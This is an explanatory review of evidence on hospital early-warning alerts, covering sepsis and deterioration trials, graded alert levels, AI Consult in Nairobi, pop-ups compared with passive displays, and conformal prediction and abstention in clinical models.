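By mid-2024, the health system had also introduced a sepsis alert and begun to review patient deaths for lessons, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*. The researchers attribute the lower mortality to staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the rapid response teams together. That is reasonable, but it means another hospital could not expect the same result from turning on the messages alone.

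### Stanford: patients on either side of the cut-off

Before-and-after comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of an alarm from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Regression discontinuity avoids much of this problem by comparing patients whose scores were just above the cut-off with patients treated in the same period whose scores were just below it.

Suppose that 28% of patients with a score of 60 need urgent help, as do 30% at 62 and 32% at 64. If the trend continued, the figure at 65 would be 33%. But an alarm goes off at 65, and only 23% of patients with that score need urgent help. Patients at 64 and 65 are almost equally ill, so the alarm and what staff did in response most likely explain the ten-point gap. Researchers fit a line to the patients on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

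The method depends on nothing else changing at exactly the alarm's cut-off score of 65. It would fail if another treatment rule used the same cut-off, or if staff could keep a patient's score below it, for example by delaying the entry of an abnormal reading. Researchers can partly check for these problems by looking for jumps at the cut-off in age, other illnesses and similar characteristics, which an alarm cannot alter.

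Gallo and colleagues used regression discontinuity to study Stanford's alert on four general medicine units. Of the 9,938 patients admitted over 22 months, 963 entered the main analysis. At the cut-off, the alert caused a 10.4 percentage point drop in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The characteristics that Gallo and colleagues measured did not jump at the cut-off.

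It is less certain that patients were better off. The nurse and physician were supposed to meet after an alert, and some of these meetings may have replaced a rapid response call, so the number of calls could fall even if just as many patients deteriorated. The New Jersey hospitals, by contrast, took an increase in rapid response visits as a sign that the alarm was working. A fall in deaths or cardiac arrests alone would be easier to interpret, but those are much rarer, and 963 patients are too few to measure a change in them precisely.

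The estimate also applies only to patients near the cut-off. At Stanford, every patient with a score of 90 had an alert and none with a score of 30 did, so there were no patients with the same score to compare them with. The alert might do more good at 80, where patients are sicker, or less at 90, where staff may already know that the patient is in trouble. Extending the two lines would not settle this, because it would assume the effect follows the same pattern at scores where nobody has observed it.

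An estimate of the alert's effect at the cut-off helps in deciding whether to move the cut-off. According to the threshold model, a response should be only just worthwhile for a patient at the cut-off. If the alert does prevent an escalation for one in ten patients who score 65, it would probably help patients who score 64 nearly as much. Stanford would then have a reason to lower the cut-off, if staff had time for the extra alerts. Because the interval around the estimate is so wide, the result supports testing a lower cut-off but not yet adopting one.

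Regression discontinuity measures an alarm's effect by comparing nearly identical patients just above and just below the cut-off. It depends on these patients being treated differently, which is also the main complaint against alarms. A hospital that showed staff every patient's probability and let them decide how to respond would have no cut-off at which to make this comparison, so it would need a trial to find out whether the display helped.

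### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have studied sepsis alerts more than most other alerts, partly because there is a clear response, giving antibiotics early. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomised trials. In one, at a single hospital, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with an early warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The flag and message cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in that group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5.

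The other trial, at a Thai hospital, found a smaller effect. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% without it, but the median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there already gave antibiotics quickly, which left less room for an alert to help.

The best-known sepsis study evaluated TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Clinicians who received an alert had to assess the patient and record whether they agreed that sepsis was likely. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the rest.

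All of these patients had an alert, so the analysis compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones, rather than care with and without TREWS. Teams that confirm alerts quickly may also be less busy or more attentive in ways the adjustment misses, and doctors may confirm straightforward cases faster than puzzling ones. The result is consistent with alerts helping when someone acts on them, but it cannot show how many patients would have received the same care at the same time without TREWS.

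Honeyford and colleagues (2020) studied a hospital network in north-west London that introduced a sepsis alert in stages. The software ran silently where staff could not yet see the alert, so the researchers could compare patients who set off a visible alert with patients who set off a hidden one. The odds of death were 24% lower with the visible alert, and among patients who needed antibiotics, the odds of getting them on time were 71% higher. The network did not introduce the alert in random order, so other improvements in sepsis care over the same period could explain part of these differences.

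Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* reports on a similar comparison, also not randomised, of alerts for general deterioration in New York. The hospital sent alerts for some of the 2,740 patients on four units and withheld them for others. When staff received the alerts, they were 43% more likely to escalate care, and the patients were less likely to die.

### Alarms that did not help

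Several alarms have made no difference to patients, and at least one may have done harm. In 2021, Wilson, Martin and colleagues published a randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in 6,030 patients at six Yale New Haven hospitals. Clinicians saw an alert that the patient had the condition, along with a set of related orders. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts.

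At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the others. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference, because the changes in care that followed the alerts did not seem to account for the deaths. A difference found in only some of a trial's hospitals is more likely to be due to chance than one found in the trial as a whole. Still, this one is too large to ignore, and it suggests that hospitals should not assume that an unnecessary alert does no harm beyond taking a few seconds of a doctor's time.

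The alert in this trial reported kidney injury that already met the standard definition on blood tests, rather than predicting it, so false alarms cannot explain the lack of benefit. A more likely reason is that no single treatment reverses the condition, so doctors who learned of it sooner had little extra to offer. In the threshold model, this means the benefit of acting was small, and no choice of cut-off could have made the alert worthwhile.

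An alert can also fail when it goes to people equipped to act. Escobar and colleagues cite a 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues in which a hospital sent automated deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients had shorter stays, but the alerts did not change intensive care admissions or deaths. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed an effect of the size Kaiser reported. Escobar and colleagues also cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated version of NEWS made no difference to deaths or intensive care admissions, and nurses largely ignored it.

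The wider literature is just as mixed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, describes one meta-analysis that found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals introduced warning scores, but most of the studies it combined were not randomised. The randomised evidence showed no clear reduction in unplanned intensive care admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports lower mortality in CONCERN, a randomised trial of a score based on nurses' records.

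With that exception, the large falls in mortality come from studies without random assignment, while REVEAL-HF and the kidney trial found none. Bias in the non-randomised studies is one possible explanation. Hospitals that install an alarm are usually trying to improve care in other ways too, and patients admitted later benefit from all of these changes.

But the randomised trials also tested weaker responses to alerts than Kaiser's. REVEAL-HF and the kidney trial showed a message to a busy doctor, whereas Kaiser paid nurses to follow up every alert. Both trials also randomised individual patients, so the same doctor could treat patients with and without alerts. Anything doctors learned from the alerts, such as checking kidney function more often, could have improved care for both groups and hidden a benefit. The trials are therefore strong evidence against adding a message alone, but weak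 evidence against a system like Kaiser's.

### What the studies can separate

Most of these studies tested a package that included a score, a cut-off, a message and people who responded to it. The comparison groups lacked several of these parts.

| Study | Comparison group | What only the alert group had |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL-HF | Random patients in the same hospitals | A one-year probability and a risk category |
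| Kidney-injury trial | Random patients in the same hospitals | An alert and a set of suggested orders |
| Kaiser | Patients from before each hospital's launch date | Alerts, remote nurses, dedicated rapid response nurses and training |
| New Jersey | Patients from before the rollout | Messages to rapid response teams, alerts in the record and training |
| Stanford | Patients just below the cut-off | A flag, a banner, mobile messages and a structured meeting |
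| London | Patients with hidden alerts | A visible alert |

Stanford's study best isolates the effect of the alarm. Patients on both sides of the cut-off were on the same units in the same months, with the same trained staff, so neither training nor a change of culture can easily explain the jump in outcomes at the cut-off. But the study can't separate the effect of the message from that of the meeting it prompted. At Kaiser, part of the benefit might have come simply from having rapid response nurses with no other patients. A hospital could test that by employing the nurses and letting them choose whom to visit without a score.

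None of these studies compares an alarm with a displayed probability in the same workflow. REVEAL-HF compared showing a probability with showing nothing, and it differs from the successful alarms in several other ways. It predicted death within a year, which seldom calls for immediate action, while Kaiser's model predicted deterioration within 12 hours. It sent its estimates to the patient's usual clinicians, while Kaiser and New Jersey used separate teams. Kaiser's remote nurses would probably also have achieved little with a bare list of one-year mortality risks.

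The successful systems differed in whether hospital staff saw the scores. In New Jersey, staff could see a patient's score in the record as well as the red alert. Kaiser hid the scores from hospital staff, but its remote nurses used them and read the chart before deciding what to pass on. A ward nurse at Kaiser therefore got a call from a colleague who had already looked into the case, rather than an alarm alone. Clinicians at Kaiser's pilot hospitals could see the scores, which might have allowed a rough comparison of the two approaches, but Escobar and colleagues left those hospitals out of the main analysis because their procedures differed in other ways.

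The missing trial would compare an alarm alone with an alarm that also shows the patient's probability, keeping the model, response team and instructions the same. It would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths. If 15.8% of alerted patients die, as at Kaiser, and adding the probability would reduce this to 14.8%, researchers would need about 20,000 alerted patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaiser's 19 hospitals took three and a half years to accumulate 43,949 stays that reached the cut-off. Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients would require more patients.

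A smaller trial could measure what the team does, such as how soon it reaches the patients who later deteriorate and how much time it spends on those who do not. On the example ward, a team that saw the probabilities could visit patients at 49% risk before those at 11%, and a few hundred alerts might be enough to show whether it does. This trial would not prove that showing the probabilities saves lives, but if the team visited patients in the same order with and without them, there would be little reason to run the larger trial.

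## Graded alerts and displays that do not interrupt

A hospital can also use a graded alert, which falls between a single alarm and a probability for every patient. It divides the scores into three or more levels, often coloured like a traffic light, and can attach a different action to each. The New Jersey hospitals did this with Epic's index, although only the red band sent a message to the rapid response team.

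### Building a three-level alert

Suppose the hospital replaces the example ward's 10% alarm with three levels, and the risks of its 1,000 patients are as follows.

| Level | Predicted risk | Action | Patients | Deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Under 20% | Routine observations | 930 | 20 (2%) |
| Yellow | 20% to 40% | A nurse checks the patient within the hour | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Red | Over 40% | The nurse calls the rapid response team | 30 | 18 (60%) |

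Each cut-off is the threshold probability for a different action. A cut-off of 20% for a bedside check means staff will accept four needless checks for each useful one. A cut-off of 40% for calling the team means they will accept only three needless calls for every two useful ones.

With a single alarm at 20%, staff would know only that the 70 flagged patients had an average risk of 43%. Based on that average, they would call the team for all 70, although the call is not worthwhile for the 40 whose risk is below 40%. With three levels, they would call the team only for the other 30. Estimating the risk as 30% for yellow patients and 60% for red ones, instead of 43% for both, also reduces the squared error by about 0.02 per flagged patient.

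However, nearly identical patients now look very different at two cut-offs instead of one. To staff who know only the averages, patients at 19% and 21% will seem to have risks of 2% and 30%, and patients at 39% and 41% will seem to have risks of 30% and 60%. Adding levels would make most of these jumps smaller but also create more of them. A score that hovers around 40% may also change colour every time the model runs. The hospital could prevent some of this by keeping a patient marked red until the score falls below, say, 35%.

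The new system also raises the lowest cut-off from 10% to 20%. As a result, 65 patients who would have set off the old alarm are now shown in green, and 10 of them deteriorate. If the hospital found that nurses were less tired of alerts after the change, the higher cut-off might be the reason, rather than the colours.

The share of patients in an alert level who have the event can differ from what the level's cut-offs suggest. Coppola, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, studied 206 children in Italian hospitals, 42 of whom needed oxygen. At a cut-off of 35%, their best model caught 93% of these children with a specificity of 91%. At a cut-off of 25%, it caught 98% with a specificity of 82%. By those figures, about 17 children scored between the two cut-offs, and two of them (12%) needed oxygen, fewer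 than the 25% to 35% that the cut-offs suggest. The numbers are too small to prove that the model was wrong, but a hospital should count the events in each level before telling staff what a colour means.

Colours also hide whether a patient is getting better or worse. On the example ward, a patient whose risk has risen from 5% to 35% and one whose risk has fallen from 60% to 35% are both shown in yellow. Butler, Doubleday and colleagues (2025), in *Be Really Careful about That*, showed 15 American doctors and nurses several designs for displaying deterioration scores. One physician said a high score would get less attention if it was falling, because the patients who were getting worse came first. Another warned against colours that differed from those already in the health record, because staff would not stop to reinterpret them in a stressful moment.

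### Likelihood alarms

The idea of an alarm that shows how likely it is to be true comes from human-factors research. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people track a target while watching a panel of numbers for signs of an event. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely the event was. The graded warnings helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. The experiment had only four participants, so it could do little more than suggest that the idea was worth testing.

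Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested both kinds of alarm on 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order chemicals while deciding whether to repair containers as they came past. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty, and only the alarm system indicated which ones might be. All three versions of the system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers and a green light for the rest.

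| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with the yes-or-no alarm, and fewer still with a four-level alarm. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

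With three alert levels, students answered every red alert but fewer than a quarter of the yellow ones. Ignoring most yellow alerts was sensible, because a yellow alert had only a 29% chance of being true and students lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault.

The same habit would be dangerous on a ward, where missing a deteriorating patient is much worse than making a needless visit. If nurses on the example ward answered yellow alerts at the students' rate, they would check about 9 of the 40 yellow patients and reach about 3 of the 12 who deteriorate.

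However, the middle level may still be useful to nurses, because they can examine a patient before deciding what to do. In an earlier experiment at the same Berlin laboratory, some participants could inspect a container before deciding whether to repair it. Those whose alarm had three levels inspected 92% of the containers with yellow alerts but only 37% of those with red ones, and repaired the other red ones without inspecting them. Those whose alarm was yes-or-no inspected nearly every container that set it off, and got less of their other work done. But inspecting a container took only a moment, and checking a patient takes a nurse several minutes.

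The students using the four-level system mostly treated amber like red and yellow like green, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected they were using it as a yes-or-no alarm with a higher cut-off. When the laboratory later tested such an alarm, users responded to nearly every alert. They missed fewer faulty containers than users of the three-level or four-level systems, even though the alarm itself missed more. A hospital whose staff ignore a yes-or-no alarm might therefore gain as much by raising its cut-off as by adding colours.

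That result also depends on the scoring. The students had only one action available, and the higher cut-off was close to the right cut-off for that action. A ward with two actions, such as a nurse's check and a call to the rapid response team, needs two cut-offs.

Graded alerts have not always helped. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one when student pilots watched for nearby aircraft. The levels reflected how close another aircraft would come, which is not quite the same as how likely the alert was to be true.

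### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a three-level alert to catch clinicians' mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, AI Consult, which used the language model GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the model reviews the record so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

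Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician can leave the decision unchanged. Red is for problems that are very likely or could do serious harm, so the colour combines probability with severity.

Penda set AI Consult's alert levels by giving the model written definitions and examples of each colour, rather than a numerical cut-off. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for missing details in the patient's history. Its criticisms were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda made the standard more lenient. Penda kept red for missing vital signs, because clinicians need those to choose tests and make a diagnosis. After clinicians complained, it also stopped the model from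 recommending tests that the clinics did not offer.

Some of the unnecessary alerts came from the software around the model. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could start a review of the section the clinician was still writing. The model then rated the unfinished section inadequate and produced another red alert. Penda changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer started a review.

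The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow because many useful suggestions did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians were pausing to see whether an alert was coming. With most alarms, staff cannot tell whether silence means the model found nothing or has not run yet.

Penda tested AI Consult by randomly giving it to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the system. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

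In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians judged care only from the records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the same care look better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

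Despite the tuning, red alerts were common. At the start of the study, 45% of visits to clinicians with AI Consult produced at least one, and by the end 35% did. Korom and colleagues see the fall as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes that set off red alerts. If so, the alerts improved clinicians' own practice rather than eroding it, perhaps because each one came with a reason.

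Forcing clinicians to see a red alert was not enough to make them act on it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the model silently for clinicians without the system for comparison. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues coach these clinicians and told each one how their results compared with others'. Unresolved red alerts fell substantially, and the system's effect on errors grew. The study therefore tested the coloured alerts in combination with a month and a half of active management, and no group received a yes-or-no version of the alerts.

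### A traffic light beside a chatbot's advice

A traffic-light display can also show clinicians how far to trust an AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from Lahore, of 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically serious errors in three of the cases.

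Half of the physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with ratings and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

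The interval is wide, so the benefit could be small. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the colours, because the same physicians saw them alongside a benchmark figure and a number. The chatbot's advice was wrong in half of the cases, which makes warnings more useful than they would be with a chatbot that is usually right. If the advice were right 95% of the time, most of the benefit would disappear, and a yellow light on good advice might lead physicians to reject it.

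### CONCERN

The strongest evidence that a graded display can help hospital patients comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that uses nurses' records. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write extra comments. The model uses these patterns to estimate the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) describe a year-long trial in four American hospitals in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, and *Nature Medicine* published the trial in 2025. They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units to show the score or not. In units that showed it, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each patient's name on the patient list, the first screen staff see when they log in. The model updated the icon every hour. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers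 could double-click the icon for details, but no pop-up appeared. The hospitals did not change their rules for responding to deterioration.

The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, which could mean staff noticed problems sooner.

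The fall in deaths may be smaller than it looks. Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the first bad event of the stay, so a patient who was transferred unexpectedly to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer, not a death. CONCERN increased these transfers, so it may have removed some deaths from the count as well as preventing others. A count of all deaths in each group would show how much this matters.

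Even with that doubt, CONCERN is an important exception to the finding that a message alone does little. The hospitals added no response team, and the display did not recommend an action. CONCERN may have succeeded because it made doctors aware of nurses' worries they might not have heard about, whereas the heart failure estimates in REVEAL-HF mostly repeated what doctors already knew. The trial did not compare the three colours with a yes-or-no alarm or a displayed probability, so it cannot show whether they were better than either.

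### Pop-ups and passive displays

CONCERN worked without interrupting anyone, but in a trial of suicide screening, clinicians almost never acted on a passive display. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, as it was in 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the software randomly chose one of two ways to tell the clinician.

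In about half of these visits, a pop-up asked the clinician to assess the patient. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel that summarises the patient's record, and the clinician could move the cursor over the words to see the same message.

| | Pop-up | Passive panel | Similar patients a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 42% | 4% | Not applicable |
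| Notes recorded an assessment | 22% | 4% | 8% |

The 42% overstates what the pop-up achieved. It counts visits in which the clinician clicked that they would assess the patient, but the notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of those 121 visits. Still, recorded assessments were about six times as common with the pop-up as with the panel. The rate with the panel was half that of the year before, when there was no prompt.

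The trial does not show that the extra screening prevented any harm. The predicted risks averaged just over 3%, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The hospital recorded none in either group. It may have missed attempts by patients who went elsewhere for care, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. If so, even showing a pop-up at 8% of visits may have been too often.

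An experiment on ordering scans had the opposite result. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)*, Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2015) asked 20 physicians to order imaging for 11 simulated patients. Some physicians got advice in pop-ups, while others had a display that stayed on the screen and showed advice of varying strength for or against a test. Physicians ordered inappropriate tests 34% of the time with pop-ups and 18% with the display. They also found the display easier to understand and more relevant, and preferred it most when the advice was ambiguous or relied on inaccurate information.

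These results may differ because of what the clinicians were already doing. The physicians in the imaging experiment were choosing a scan, so advice about scans was relevant. The neurologists were treating movement disorders or memory problems and may not have been thinking about suicide. A passive display can improve a decision that a clinician is already making, but it is less likely to prompt the clinician to consider a different one.

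The two studies also measured success differently. Walsh and colleagues counted how often clinicians took the action the alert recommended, whether or not the patient needed it. Rayo and colleagues counted how often physicians made a poor choice, including when the advice was unreliable. A pop-up that makes clinicians comply will do well on Walsh's measure, but it can do badly on Rayo's if they follow bad advice or dismiss good advice along with the bad.

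The passive displays also differed from each other, as the suicide panel showed the same words for every flagged patient while the imaging display showed how strong the advice was. The physicians in the simulation probably also looked at their screens more carefully than neurologists do in a busy clinic. The imaging display differed from the pop-ups in both grading and interruption, so the experiment cannot show which one made the difference.

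The location of a passive display may matter as much as its content. CONCERN's icons were on the list that staff use to find their patients, and the whole team could see them throughout the shift. In a short clinic visit, only one clinician can notice a line in a side panel, and only during that visit. Penda had a similar problem with an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only on request and which clinicians used in about 60% of visits.

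Walsh and colleagues suggest pop-ups where too few patients get screened, and passive displays where clinicians mainly need to keep the risk in mind without being interrupted. A graded alert can use both, as AI Consult does. On the example ward, red alerts could interrupt a nurse for 30 patients, while the 40 yellow patients would appear only on the patient list. But if nurses acted on yellow as rarely as the neurologists acted on the panel, they would check one or two of those 40. The hospital would need to schedule reviews of the yellow patients, such as at the start of each shift, or more often to keep its promise of a check within the hour.

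## Showing uncertainty and declining to predict

A nurse who reads that a patient has a 30% risk of deteriorating still does not know how reliable that estimate is. The model may have learned from thousands of similar patients, or from so few that the true risk could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. That range shows uncertainty about the probability itself, in addition to the uncertainty about the patient's outcome that the 30% already expresses.

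Few systems show that doubt. Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 systems that were in clinical use or open to the public (*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Forty expressed no uncertainty, and 68 gave only a probability. Some of the other 22 just restated the probability in another form, such as a number of people out of 100.

### When doubt should change a decision

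If staff have to decide at once, doubt about a patient's estimated risk of 30% should not change their decision, provided that 30% is a fair average of the possibilities. Suppose that in one group of 100 patients, everyone has a risk of 30%. In another group of 100, half have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%, but nobody can tell which patients are which. About 30 patients will deteriorate in either group, so calling a doctor for all 100 does the same amount of good.

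Uncertainty about a patient's risk matters when someone can resolve it in time to change a decision. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 30% without a lactate result. A normal result would lower the estimate to 10%, a raised one would increase it to 50%, and the two are equally likely. If calling a doctor is worthwhile at 10% or more, the nurse should call without waiting for the test. But if moving the patient to intensive care is worthwhile only at 40% or more, the test could change that decision.

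Without the test, staff would move none of these patients. If they tested 100 of them, they would move the 50 with raised lactate, of whom 25 would deteriorate. At a threshold of 40%, three needless moves cancel out two useful ones, so the 25 needless moves cancel out about 17 of the useful ones, and the 100 tests yield a net gain of about 8 useful moves. For a patient at 30% risk whose lactate result is already in the record, repeating the test would probably gain little.

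A test may not help when a risk estimate is uncertain because the model has seen few similar patients, but the doctor can use that uncertainty to decide how much weight to give other knowledge. Suppose a model gives a transplant patient a risk of 8% because 1 of the 12 transplant patients in its training data deteriorated. The doctor, who has treated many such patients, would put the risk at 20%. If the doctor's experience deserves as much weight as another 12 patients, the combined estimate is 3.4 out of 24, or 14%, which is above the ward's 10% cut-off. If the model's 8% had come from 1,000 transplant patients, the doctor's estimate would hardly change it, but a doctor who sees only "8%" cannot tell which case applies.

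### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and gives the rate at which such sets will contain the right one. The usual version needs a trained model and a separate group of past patients whose diagnoses are known (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025, *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*).

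Suppose a model assigns probabilities that add up to 100% to three causes of breathlessness: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The developers have set aside nine past patients, each with one of these causes. They want the model to give a set of possible causes for each new patient, and they want these sets to contain the right cause 80% of the time.

They first score how badly the model did on each of the nine. A standard score, which *ConfAgents* (2025) uses for medical diagnosis, is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the model gave the right cause a probability of 95%, the score is 0.05. Suppose the nine scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

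The developers then choose a cut-off from this list using the rule in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023). They add one to the number of patients, multiply by the coverage they want and round up. For 80% coverage, 10 × 0.80 is 8, so the cut-off is the eighth-smallest score, 0.70. For each new patient, the software lists every cause that would score 0.70 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 30%. For 90% coverage, the cut-off would be the ninth-smallest score, 0.90, and the software would list every cause with a probability of at least 10%.

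| Model's probabilities for a new patient | Set with 80% coverage | Set with 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia 85%, heart failure 12%, COPD 3% | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| Pneumonia 48%, heart failure 37%, COPD 15% | Pneumonia, heart failure | All three |

A longer set means that the prediction is less certain. Higher coverage also makes sets longer, because the method achieves it by including more options (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025). With only nine scores, 95% coverage would require the tenth-smallest, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to list all three causes for every patient.

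The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the score for the patient's true cause is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, and a poor model can reach the same coverage with longer sets.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of models that screen for eye disease. One model's uncorrected prediction sets almost never contained the right answer, and conformal prediction brought their coverage close to the target. But the model's probabilities stayed as wrong as before, so a doctor who read them instead of the set would still be misled.

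### What the guarantee leaves out

The stated coverage is an average over all patients. If the prediction sets are right for 95% of 900 younger patients and only 45% of 100 older ones, overall coverage is still 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data.

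Average coverage is especially misleading when the event is rare. On the example ward, a system that gave every patient the set "stays well" would have 95% coverage and miss all 50 patients who deteriorate. Developers can prevent this by calculating separate cut-offs from patients who deteriorated and patients who did not.

The guarantee also fails if the population changes. A hospital that opens a transplant unit will start seeing patients unlike those whose records it set aside, and its prediction sets may then include the true outcome less often than stated.

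Even in an unchanged population, one small group of set-aside patients can give a bad cut-off by chance. The guaranteed coverage is an average over all the groups that developers might have drawn, but a hospital usually draws only one. Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue, with a target coverage of 90%. With ten set-aside images, 19% of the cut-offs gave coverage below 85%. This problem disappeared only with 200 images. The nine breathless patients are also too few. A formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives about a one in five chance that sets with a stated coverage of 80% would be right less than 70% of the time.

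### COMPOSER

COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, uses a conformal method to decide whether to make a prediction (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). Every hour, the software compares a patient's data with two stored groups of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each group, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the patient. If that share is 5% or less in both groups, the software labels the patient "indeterminate" and gives no score. Missing measurements, data errors and unfamiliar kinds of patient can lead to this label.

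In tests on 515,720 patients from two health systems, COMPOSER withheld about 20% of hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. It typically withheld every prediction around the onset of sepsis for only about 1% of patients with the condition.

These rates suggest that COMPOSER mostly returns patients at fairly low risk to staff, although a common objection to abstention is that it returns the hardest cases. If a model withheld predictions at the same rates on the example ward, 194 of the 1,000 patients would have no prediction, and 4 of them (2%) would deteriorate. That is below the ward's average of 5% and well below a threshold of 10%, so staff using that threshold could not justify a special visit to all 194. They would still need to know who the 194 were, because a missing prediction should not reassure a nurse who is already worried.

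Shashikumar and colleagues attribute a large reduction in false alarms to abstention. At the rates measured in intensive care at the hospital whose data were not used in training, COMPOSER would raise about 21 false alarms a day in a 20-bed unit, compared with 142 for a simpler neural network. But the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of giving older measurements less weight, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from abstention.

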